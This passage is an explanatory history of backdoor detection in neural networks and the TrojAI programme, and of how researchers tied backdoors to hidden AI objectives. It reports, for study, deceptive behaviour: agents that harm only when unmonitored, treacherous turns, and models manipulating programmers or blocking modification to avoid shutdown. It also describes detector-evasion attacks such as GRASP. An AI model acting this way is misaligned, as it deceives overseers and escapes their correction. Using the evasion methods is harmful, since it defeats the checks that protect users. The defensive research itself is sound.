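If mask sizes are normally distributed, the constant 1.4826 puts the index on roughly the same scale as a number of standard deviations. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

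In an invented example, a sign classifier has ten labels. Nine of the masks range in size from 57 to 65 in steps of 1, and the mask for "speed-limit sign" has size 12.

1. In order, the two middle sizes are 60 and 61, so the median is 60.5.
2. The distances from the median, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 48.5. The two middle ones are both 2.5, so the MAD is 2.5.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 3.71.
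4. The index for "speed-limit sign" is 48.5 divided by 3.71, or about 13.1, far above the threshold. The next highest belongs to the mask of size 65, at 1.2.

The median matters here because an extreme value hardly changes it. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the small mask would lower the mean to 56.1 and raise the standard deviation to 14.9, so the mask would be only about three standard deviations below the mean.

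Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored face, digit and traffic-sign networks and a clean version of each. They made four of the backdoored networks by the method of Gu and colleagues and got the other two from Liu, Ma and colleagues. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2, though the sample was small. The detection method was less precise about individual labels. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the attacked label and 23 others that had not been attacked. Wang, Yao and colleagues do not regard this as a serious problem, because those labels are easier to reach than the rest. The full search on that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Ending the search early for all but the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others cut the time to 1.3 hours.

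The method makes several assumptions about the trigger, and attackers can break each of them.

Comparing the masks for each label reveals a backdoor only if the trigger is small. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged a white-square trigger for a traffic-sign network, the target label's mask no longer stood out once the square covered more than about a fifth of the image.

The method also requires most labels to be clean. If an attacker backdoored five of the example's ten labels, giving them masks of size 12, and the other five had masks of 57 to 61, the median would fall to 34.5 and the MAD would rise to 22.5. No label would then have an index above 0.8. In a network that classified 43 types of traffic sign, detection became very difficult when the attacker targeted more than eight labels.

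The trigger should work whatever the original label was, but the sticker in the stop-sign example may not, because the attacker put it only on stop signs. Wang, Yao and colleagues call this a partial backdoor, and to find one they search every pair of original and target labels separately. This worked in their one test, on handwritten digits, but it multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

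Finally, the trigger must be one fixed pattern that can be added to the pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that earlier inversion methods miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes an attack that hides a different, invisible disturbance in each picture. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) deal with an attack that has no trigger, because the attacker wants the network to mislabel only a few particular images.

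Words, unlike pixel values, cannot be adjusted in small steps. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, solves this problem by searching over the probability that each word belongs to the trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the US intelligence programme TrojAI, although they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

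Inversion would be harder still to apply to a hidden objective. Neural Cleanse can try every possible target because a classifier has a fixed list of labels, but nobody has a list of every objective a model might have. The condition that reveals the objective may also be something a tester can't add to an input. For example, the grid agent from the first section changes course when training ends, and placing a mask over a picture of the grid would not trigger that change.

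### Stimulating neurons and training a detector

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (artificial brain stimulation), test the network's neurons one at a time. They set a neuron's output to a range of levels and observe how the scores for the labels change. Usually the effect depends on the picture. If a high setting strongly raises the score for one label, such as "speed-limit sign", whatever the picture shows, they treat the neuron as a suspect. They then use optimisation to search for an input pattern that activates it, to check whether a real trigger could have the same effect.

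This approach doesn't require the trigger to be small, and it needs only one image per label. Liu, Lee and colleagues report detecting over 90% of backdoored networks in most of their tests across six datasets. They say that Neural Cleanse needs many images and small triggers to work well. But ABS depends on one or a few neurons being able to switch on the backdoor. If the attacker spread the effect over hundreds of neurons, stimulating them one by one might reveal nothing unusual.

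Wang, Yao and colleagues found that, in their backdoored networks, the 1% of neurons in one late layer that responded most to the trigger were enough to make the attack work. Yet in the traffic-sign network they had to disable close to 30% of that layer to stop the attack, because other neurons could produce the same effect. A few neurons may therefore be enough to reveal a backdoor even when others also carry it. A hidden objective might not be concentrated in so few places, particularly if the model pursued it through the same mechanisms it used for its ordinary work.

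A defender can also train a classifier to recognize backdoored networks. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes MNTD, a meta-classifier that takes another network as its input and gives the probability that it has a backdoor. The defender first trains many small networks, some clean and some with randomly chosen backdoors, then runs the same set of query inputs through all of them and records their outputs. These outputs, labeled by whether each network has a backdoor, are the training data for the meta-classifier. The same training also adjusts the query inputs to draw out the differences between clean and backdoored networks. To check a new network, the defender runs the queries through it and passes the outputs to the meta-classifier.

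*Universal Litmus Patterns: Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) presents a similar detector that also learns its test images. Its AUROC was close to 100% on networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 96% on those trained on traffic signs, and 94% on those trained on a larger collection of photographs.

A meta-classifier can work without a small trigger or a concentrated backdoor, but only if new backdoors resemble those in its training set. High scores on networks from the same laboratory don't show how well it would detect a new kind of attack. The need for resemblance matters most for hidden objectives, because researchers would first have to build many models with known hidden objectives and then argue that objectives that arose by accident would look similar from the outside.

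### Detecting a backdoor and characterising it

A detector can be right that a network has a backdoor without showing what the backdoor does. Wang, Yao and colleagues use "detecting" a backdoor to mean deciding whether there is one and, if so, which label it targets, and "identifying" it to mean recovering the trigger. Their results show that detection can succeed even when the recovered trigger is very different from the attacker's. The table compares the sizes of the attackers' masks with those of the masks that their search recovered.

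| Backdoored network | Attacker's mask | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, trigger a square (Liu, Ma and colleagues) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, trigger a watermark (Liu, Ma and colleagues) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else and looked quite different. The detector was still right that these networks had a backdoor, because the recovered trigger also made them give the target label.

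The mistake mattered when Wang, Yao and colleagues tried to remove the square-trigger backdoor by disabling the neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. With 30% of that layer's neurons disabled, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have wrongly concluded that it had worked. The researchers got better results when they added the recovered trigger to some training images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network a little further. The real trigger then worked just 3.7% of the time. However, retraining on clean images alone cut that figure to 10.9%, so this particular backdoor was easy to remove.

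In the traffic-sign network with many attacked labels, by contrast, the search recovered the correct trigger for each attacked label, but the anomaly index missed the backdoors. A person looking at the recovered patterns could have spotted them.

Methods that use the training data can be more informative than a meta-classifier, because they lead to actual examples rather than only a probability. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues hid a backdoor in a film-review classifier by adding the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them as negative. When they listed the main topics in the suspicious cluster, this word came first, followed by words such as "good" and "fun". Anyone reading the list could work out both the trigger and its effect.

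The trigger and target label fully describe a backdoor in a classifier, but not in an agent. A tester who discovered that the grid agent changes its behaviour in round three would know the trigger, but would still have to work out that the agent was heading for corner B.

### Who worked on detection

Most of these methods came from computer security. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists Neural Cleanse under the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and STRIP under that year's Annual Computer Security Applications Conference. Liu, Lee and colleagues presented ABS in November 2019 at a security conference run by the Association for Computing Machinery. Five of the six ABS authors had also worked on the trojaning attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues.

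Machine-learning researchers also worked on the problem. Mądry, at MIT, had already co-written a well-known paper on training networks to resist adversarial examples. He and his co-authors applied robust statistics to finding backdoors. Kolouri's paper appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2020.

Activation clustering appeared at a workshop on AI safety in January 2019, but Chen, Carvalho and colleagues use "safety" in its everyday engineering sense. The venue therefore does not show that people worried about hidden objectives were already involved. They are concerned with systems that may fail because someone has tampered with the data, and their example of harm is a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. Their paper, like those on spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse, attributes the hidden behaviour to an outside attacker.

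## What did the US intelligence programme TrojAI set out to do, and what did it find?

In 2019 the US government began funding research into the outside attacker that those papers describe. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme to researchers in February and called for proposals in May. Work started in 2020. IARPA had planned a two-year programme, but in 2022 it extended the work and asked the teams to remove backdoors as well as detect them. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

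### The 2019 call

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued jointly with IARPA, illustrates the danger with Gu and colleagues' example of the stop sign and the yellow sticker. IARPA's later fact sheet, *TrojAI*, uses an example closer to the agency's own work. In it, a network distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but an adversary has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

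In its call, IARPA gave several reasons for not relying on cleaner data or safer suppliers. Training sets can hold a billion items collected from the public, too many to check. Developers often adapt a network published by someone else, and a backdoor can survive the adaptation. Vendors may be "malicious, compromised or incompetent". IARPA therefore focused on the point when a user has the finished network and must decide whether to deploy it.

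The call attributes every deliberate hidden behaviour to an adversary. Its technical sections do not mention networks with aims of their own or long-term risk from advanced AI.

The research teams had to write software to estimate the probability that a network had a backdoor. The software received what a buyer of the network might have, including the weights, the source code and some clean examples, but not the training data. IARPA planned to make the task harder in stages.

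| | First stage | Possible later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Public networks to learn from | About 1,000, half backdoored | As few as 3, all clean |
| Sealed test networks | 100, half backdoored | 1,000, as few as 2% backdoored |
| Time for each test network | About 15 minutes | About 1.5 minutes |
| Clean examples per label | 100 | 5 or fewer, and none for some labels |
| Inputs | Images with 5 possible labels | Audio and text as well |

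The time limits come from allowing 24 hours for the whole test set on a machine with one graphics processor. In the first stage, the teams also learned the trigger and target label of each backdoored public network. Every trigger was a single-colour polygon with at most 12 sides, covering 2% to 25% of the object in the picture. It made the network assign the same label to images of every kind.

IARPA also barred the detection software from using training logs, comparing the network with a copy known to be clean, trying every possible trigger, or relying on knowledge of how the attacker had inserted the backdoor. People could help train a detector beforehand, but they could not help it decide whether a network had a backdoor. In the previous section's traffic-sign example, a person might have spotted backdoors that the anomaly index missed, but this rule excluded that approach.

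Developing new attacks, including ones designed to evade detection, was also out of scope. The testers could use any attacks that other researchers published, but the teams would not face an opponent who adapted to their detectors.

The programme was small at first. In its call, IARPA expected to support eight to ten senior researchers, each for a fifth of their time, and 16 to 20 students and junior researchers a year. IARPA wanted them to work as one team, with weekly meetings and public code.

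### Scoring a forecast

IARPA first judged detectors by their log score, also known as cross entropy. For a single network it is

$$-\bigl[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability of a backdoor and $y$ is 1 if the network has one and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a detector forecasts 0.9 and the network is backdoored, the score is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. If the network is clean, the score is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.303. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.693 either way.

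A detector that always gives a probability of 0.5 therefore averages 0.693. The goal for each stage was to halve the gap between guessing and a perfect score, which meant an average of 0.347 when half the networks had backdoors. A detector that always gives a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 passes with an average of 0.325 if it favours the correct answer on nine networks out of ten, but fails with an average of 0.545 if it does so on eight.

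The log score penalises confident mistakes so heavily that teams learned to keep their forecasts away from 0 and 1. In the August 2020 round, Indiana University's detector had an AUROC of 71%, clearly better than chance, but its log score was 6.19, about nine times as bad as answering 0.5 every time. Reese and colleagues write that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid these penalties, and the programme eventually made AUROC its main measure.

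The call had proposed stages in which only 2% of the networks had backdoors, but across the whole programme about half did. The results therefore give little idea of how many false alarms a user would face if backdoors were rare in practice.

### Results by round

NIST tested each submission in a virtual machine with no internet access and posted the results on a public leaderboard. By the end of the programme, the testers had built 19,264 networks in 27 datasets, from tiny malware detectors to language models with nine billion weights. They also made the triggers harder to find, for example by using a colour filter over the whole picture, or a patch that worked only on one kind of object or in one position.

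Most detectors used either trigger inversion or weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the stored weights without using inputs. The table shows the best AUROC listed for selected rounds in the final report's chapters on these methods, with a dash where none is listed.

| Round | Type of network | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 91% | – |
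| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 93% | – |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 95% | – |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 92% | – |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 96% | 96% |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 86% | 99% |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 93% | 75% |
| July 2023 | Agents in a grid world | 100% | 100% |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 99% | 99% |
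| February 2024 | Network-traffic classifiers | 71% | 72% |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 100% | – |

The programme met its original goal in each of the nine rounds from June 2020 to January 2022, with the best log score between 0.26 and 0.34, below the target maximum of 0.347. These are good results for automatic software that has never seen the trigger. But in most rounds the teams had dozens or hundreds of labelled networks from the same source as the test networks, which a customer with one suspicious download would not have.

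### Weights against triggers

A typical weight-analysis detector is a meta-classifier that uses simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as their mean, extremes and singular values. Once trained, it can be very fast. One from the International Computer Science Institute examined all the agents in the July 2023 round in about ten minutes, though it needed 34 hours for the object detectors in the February 2023 round.

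This approach worked best on small networks. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network has more weights than its task requires, so a backdoor can be spread thinly over them. Detection was also easier when the testers had further trained a public network, because a detector could subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Networks trained from scratch each started from different random weights, so there was no original to subtract.

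Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion the more powerful method. It produces a candidate trigger as evidence rather than just a probability, but it takes a lot of computing time. For the object detectors of August 2022, teams had ten minutes per network, and existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS would have taken about 50 hours. Purdue University's team cut this to a few hundred seconds by first trying all the possible detections together for a few steps, then concentrating on the most promising.

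Researchers in the programme also found a way to defeat many inversion methods. These methods search for a trigger by following gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. A backdoored network's output is usually stable for inputs near the trigger, but the researchers designed an attack, called GRASP, that makes it change more sharply there. They reported that GRASP evaded gradient-based detectors without weakening the backdoor.

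Neither family of methods transferred easily from one kind of network to another. The general idea might carry over from images to text, but adapting it took the teams substantial work, and a detector that did well in one domain often failed in the next. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply these tools to hidden objectives, which may differ from a planted image trigger much more than a text trigger does.

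### Removing a backdoor

The extension of 2022 added removal because discarding an expensive network is often impractical. NIST scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is the network's accuracy on clean inputs. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9%, but also cuts accuracy from 95% to 76%, scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For a network that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set at 1.

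The results for image classifiers were encouraging. The research institute SRI International trained a separate network to correct a classifier's internal activations as it processed each image. SRI trained this network on 288 similar classifiers, half of which had known backdoors, and it achieved a fidelity above 0.9.

Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from the end of 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the backdoors still worked about 66% of the time. An entry that changed nothing would still have scored about 0.43, because a clean model left alone gets a fidelity of 1 and the leaderboard's averages imply that about 9 of the 21 models were clean. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 40.5%, but it damaged the models so badly that their average on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

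Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. A defender can make a backdoor less reliable but cannot be certain it is gone.

### Large language models and the position in 2026

The perfect detection score for language models in April 2024 seems to contradict the final report's verdict that such models are a "security crisis" and make traditional detection methods obsolete. Much of the difference comes from how the testers built that round. They used only 12 sealed test models, and each backdoor tied a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model that had seen this phrase many times during its extra training would complete it whenever given the word "mercury", so the trigger was easy to extract.

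Purdue's detector, BAIT, exploits the same weakness in the reply. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and looks for a continuation that the model produces with suspiciously high probability, whatever the prompt. It found the planted replies without searching for the triggers.

The testers then built backdoors that had no single fixed reply. In these later models, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to it. The models wrote advertisements that had not been in their training data. A method that looks for one fixed reply would presumably struggle to find these backdoors.

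The trigger can be just as hard to identify. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, an attack by other researchers in which a language-model agent does harm only if it concludes that no human is monitoring it. The agent infers this from ordinary details of its situation, such as a setting that lets it act without asking the user to confirm. No particular phrase or image patch triggers the attack, so inversion cannot recover one.

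Two years earlier, the programme's manager, Reese, had sounded more hopeful, saying in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that the teams were "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem", while acknowledging that larger models were harder to check. IARPA's fact sheet of November 2024, however, described most attacks as "currently undetectable or unknown".

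Reese and colleagues say that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in real attacks. They also say that researchers ran the programme's detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but the detectors are weakest on the large models that people now use most.

IARPA also wanted the wider research community to take part, so it made the datasets and the leaderboard public. Researchers around the world used the datasets, but according to the final report, the programme engaged with outsiders less than IARPA had hoped.

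### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Ordinary training leaves errors in a network, and some behave just like a backdoor. A pattern may reliably switch the network's answer, from many angles and in different lighting, even though nobody put it there. In the 2019 call, the U.S. Army Research Office described these errors as "natural" and expected detectors to flag them by mistake. To make them rarer, IARPA planned to train the networks to resist adversarial examples and to use triggers above a minimum size.

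Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme, because detectors can't easily distinguish a consistent mistake planted by an attacker from one caused by poor training. In the object-detection rounds, ordinary networks contained patches that worked as triggers more than 50% of the time. The triggers that detectors recovered from backdoored networks often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone could not separate the two kinds of network.

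Purdue's team built a filter for this problem, called Ex-Ray. Suppose that a scanner finds a patch which makes a network label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray does the following:

1. It takes clean images of both signs and records the outputs of the neurons in one of the network's layers.
2. It finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping the outputs also swaps the labels, in both directions. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the two signs.
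3. It repeats the search with plain stop signs and stop signs that carry the patch, to find the neurons through which the patch works.
4. If the two sets overlap substantially, it judges the patch natural. The patch is imitating features that the network already uses to recognise a speed-limit sign.

A planted trigger should work through different neurons, because a yellow square has nothing to do with how the two signs normally differ. The filter raised the ABS scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41% and Neural Cleanse's by 25%.

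By the end of the programme, researchers regarded these weaknesses, which they called natural trojans, as a finding in their own right. The final report's example is a network that learned to associate cows with grass because its training pictures of cows nearly always included grass. Someone who noticed this could exploit it like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear, and that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

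Natural trojans resemble hidden objectives in one important way, because both would arise from ordinary training, with no attacker who could identify the trigger. They show that testing can miss a behaviour nobody intended, but they are not evidence that a network has hidden aims. The cow classifier has learned the wrong cue and has no reason to conceal it.

The programme's scoring also penalised the detection of natural trojans, which nobody had planted. A network with only a natural trojan counted as clean, so flagging it lowered a detector's score. Filters like Ex-Ray were therefore trained and tuned to screen out unplanned behaviour, the kind that matters most to someone worried about hidden objectives.

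### Agents with a second goal

The reinforcement-learning rounds produced something closer to a hidden objective. Encouraged by Kiourti and colleagues' attack on Atari agents, the testers built backdoored agents of their own. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes one that played a boxing game. Over 100 games, its average score was 52.22 without the trigger and −62.69 with it. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), by Ashcraft and Karra, explains how to get this result in the same game by reversing the sign of the reward whenever the trigger is active, which trains the agent to lose rather than merely to play badly.

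The later agents moved around a grid, trying to reach a green square without stepping into lava. Reaching it at step $t$ of at most $T$ earned

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

so it paid to be quick. When the trigger was present, the testers rewarded the agent for entering lava instead. In one version, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that could also occur by chance. Once the agent had seen it, the altered reward applied for the rest of the run, and only the lava in the cross counted. The agent therefore had to make its way to a particular place. In another version, it saw the trigger early and had to remember it until it reached a fork, where it took the wrong turning.

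In a third environment, a simulated vehicle steered towards a target and away from an obstacle. The trigger was how other objects moved around it. If they flanked or followed the vehicle, it headed for the obstacle.

The Atari agents of 2019 had learned to repeat one action or move at random when the trigger appeared. These later agents learned to reach a different destination, which is much more like having a second goal, although the testers had chosen that goal.

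SRI found that the second goal left traces even when the trigger was absent. Its detector measures how strongly each part of an agent's view affects its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In a normal agent, nearby lava makes moving forward less likely. In the backdoored agent shown in the final report, lava did not have this effect. A classifier trained on such measurements had an AUROC of 99% in the first lava environment and 98% in the version with randomly placed lava, without further tuning.

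This is one of the programme's more promising results for hidden objectives, because the detector did not need to reproduce the trigger. But like other meta-classifiers, it had to learn from labelled examples, including agents that the testers had trained to seek lava.

### The attempt to produce a treacherous turn

The testers also tried to make a hidden aim arise during training. Reese and colleagues cite Bostrom's "treacherous turn" and retell his example of a paperclip-making machine that obeys its human observers while they can switch it off, then turns everything it can reach, including people, into material for paperclips.

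The experiment reduced this to simple simulated environments. A signal, or in some cases another agent, stood for the human observer, and the testers set the rewards so that a turn would increase the agent's reward. They then trained agents by reinforcement learning and watched for one that behaved well under observation and defected later. No agent did this in any environment they tried. Yet they could easily produce agents that behaved this way by poisoning the training, as in the lava rounds, or by imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy examples of a behaviour.

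The negative result is weak evidence that such turns are unlikely. Reese and colleagues describe it in a single paragraph and don't say how many agents they trained, how the rewards worked or what would have counted as a turn. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a deceptive model must represent that training is selecting it and expect that selection to end. A small agent in a simple environment may be unable to do either, and if so, its failure to turn is little evidence about more capable systems.

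The same team could easily implant the behaviour but could not get it to develop on its own. An implanted backdoor can therefore show what a treacherous turn would look like and give researchers something to test detectors on, but the ease of implanting one is no evidence that training would ever produce one unaided.

The date of this experiment is unclear. Reese and colleagues say that the programme was interested in treacherous turns "early on", and they place the experiment after the team's first successes with backdoored agents. They describe it alongside work on groups of agents that Ashcraft and Karra published in June 2021, so it plausibly took place around then, but it could have happened at any time before the programme ended. The 2019 call does not mention treacherous turns, so the early interest that Reese and colleagues recall in 2026 does not establish that the programme began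 with hidden objectives in mind.

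## Who compared backdoors to hidden objectives, and what did they tell different readers?

Several texts from 2021 and 2022 connected backdoors with an AI that turns against its makers, which TrojAI's 2019 call had not done. Most were by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors. He made the connection more openly for some readers than for others, and he explained why.

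### Before 2021

It is not clear who first compared backdoors to hidden objectives. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, had described the worry about hidden objectives in detail by June 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In the section *Deceptive Alignment*, they consider a model that does more than wait for training to end. It might exploit weaknesses in the software it runs on so that nobody can modify it, or manipulate its programmers because they could shut it down or decide not to deploy it. Their scenario of how this could end in catastrophe comes from Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center.

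By then security researchers had been publishing on backdoors for two years. Anyone who followed both subjects could have noticed the similarity, and alignment researchers may well have mentioned it before 2021.

Researchers connected with TrojAI also made the comparison, though it is uncertain when they started. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) appears to describe the experiments that Reese and colleagues summarised in a paragraph, and it qualifies their statement that no agent ever turned. A "highly simplified" treacherous turn arose from ordinary reinforcement learning in a small grid world designed by another researcher, Trazzi, but the researchers could not produce a more general form. They then used backdoor techniques to train the behaviour into agents directly, which also worked in a second environment, the Absent Supervisor. They used backdoors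 to create an example of the behaviour, whereas Hendrycks was more interested in whether people who learned to find backdoors would get better at finding hidden behaviour in general.

### A paper for machine-learning researchers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, from September 2021, is a list of research problems by Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. They sort the problems into four groups: withstanding attacks and unusual events (robustness), spotting hazards (monitoring), giving models the right objectives (alignment), and addressing dangers in the wider setting, such as cyberattacks. They put backdoors under monitoring, in a part headed "Hidden Model Functionality".

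The section on backdoors reads like the security papers it cites. Its main example is a face-recognition system that lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. Attackers can plant such a backdoor by uploading a few poisoned images, sentences or pieces of code to sites such as Flickr, Twitter or GitHub, where developers collect training data. If many developers build on one compromised model, the backdoor spreads to their models.

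Hendrycks and colleagues consider one class of backdoor particularly important, in which a trigger could make an agent or a language model start "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions". That description would fit Bostrom's treacherous turn almost as well as sabotage, but in their discussion an adversary always chooses the trigger.

The next section covers abilities that appear in large models without an adversary or anyone else intending them, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 learned arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught it. Hendrycks and colleagues then suggest that future models might learn to behave covertly. They mention digital organisms, small programs that evolve inside a computer, which came to detect when a researcher was monitoring them. The organisms "played dead" during the check and behaved differently afterwards. Volkswagen's engineers built cars that passed emissions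 tests by running differently while being tested. An advanced AI might become deceptive without any malice, because deception earned it more human approval.

The two sections share a heading, and two suggestions also connect them, but neither section states that a backdoor resembles a deceptive AI. The paper recommends a competition in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors, partly as a way of "grounding general hidden model functionality detection research". It also suggests that researchers implant hidden functions in models to check whether their detection methods can find a known flaw.

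The second suggestion is modest, and I would be hard to quarrel with it.

If a detector misses a deliberately planted flaw, such as a backdoor, there is no reason to trust it to find unplanted ones. Passing the test proves less, because an unplanted flaw may look quite different. A backdoor can therefore expose a bad detector without resembling a hidden objective in every respect.

The paper recommends better detectors so that developers avoid deploying models that "may take unexpected turns". This phrase may hint at Bostrom's treacherous turn, which his readers might recognize but most machine-learning researchers would miss. It comes from a revised version of the paper, and the wording may have been different in September 2021.

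AIhub's *unsolved ml safety problems*, dated 26 October 2021, reprinted the authors' summary of the paper for AI researchers. For readers interested in AI ethics, they wrote a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in which they hoped to "see the ML Safety community grow". It describes one task of monitoring as discovering "unintended model functionality". The word "unintended" fits a hidden objective that arises in training, but not a backdoor, which an attacker intends.

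### What Hendrycks told alignment researchers

Hendrycks was much more explicit in the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest for people who already work on alignment. In a long comment in issue 167, he went through the problems the paper describes and explained how each relates to existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

He writes that work on hidden model functionality "helps avoid treacherous turns". He calls backdoors "a potentially useful related problem" because they involve detecting "latent but potential sharp changes in behavior".

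He claims only that both behaviours are absent in ordinary use and then appear suddenly. He does not claim that they have similar causes, or that a detector built for one would work on the other. Backdoors were also a small part of his case. He calls anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or events, "indispensable" for catching deceptive systems, and says he would have enjoyed discussing it at length.

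The comment also explains why the paper contains so little of this. The authors were writing for machine-learning researchers and did not want to alienate them, so they avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead.

They treated "inner optimization", the subject of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, in much the same way. Hendrycks says they used systems theory, the study of how complex organisations and machines behave, to motivate it because he expected other readers to find that more convincing. In their own paper, they write that when a large system breaks a goal into smaller ones, the parts may put their own goals first, and the system may then pursue something other than its written objective. A machine-learning researcher could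 agree with all of this passage without realising that some of the authors' colleagues feared a model that deceives its trainers.

### Two texts about existential risk

In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which returned to the same problems for readers who wanted the full argument. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members worry about existential risk, or "x-risk". The post begins by explaining that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject.

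The post's entry on "Trojan Horse Models" starts with the usual definition of a backdoor, then describes an agent that carries out a destructive plan when it receives a secret instruction. It then describes the research area as finding hidden functions "that could precipitate a treacherous turn". The security researchers who created the field would probably not have described it that way, and the post acknowledges that people do not usually associate backdoors with safety. It presents this as an opportunity to steer the field towards existential risk and to give safety researchers publications that would help their careers.

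The post rates each problem out of three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. It gives backdoors three for importance, because treacherous turns are a major source of existential risk and backdoor research is "one way to make initial progress". It gives them two for neglectedness, because the field was only five years old, and two for tractability. Researchers had benchmarks and plenty of easy problems left, but finding and reconstructing backdoors was generally difficult.

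Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give backdoors the same ratings and list them beside 11 other problems. They advise individual researchers to consider the product of the three factors. They call the ratings rough estimates, so multiplying them gives only a crude comparison between backdoors and the other problems.

| Research problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
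|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Nine of the 12 problems have the top rating for importance, so that rating barely distinguishes backdoors from the others. Backdoors tie for fifth place when the problems are ranked by the product of the ratings. Honest AI, which tries to make models assert only what they believe, addresses treacherous turns more directly and ranks higher because fewer people were working on it.

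The forum post also lists three criticisms of backdoor research. The first is that existing backdoors mostly switch one label for another, whereas real hidden behaviour might be more complicated, and studying harder versions of the problem might still not help with treacherous turns. The second is that real hidden behaviour might be easy to spot, because an AI's bad intentions could show in its train of thought or because large-scale deception is hard to keep up. The third is that real behaviour might be hidden so differently from anything people plant that backdoor detectors would miss it.

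Unlike the others, the second criticism implies that backdoor research is unnecessary rather than inadequate. The post answers none of these criticisms. Its authors say they do not necessarily agree with the criticisms they list, and include them so that readers know the arguments against each area.

### Backdoors as a "microcosm"

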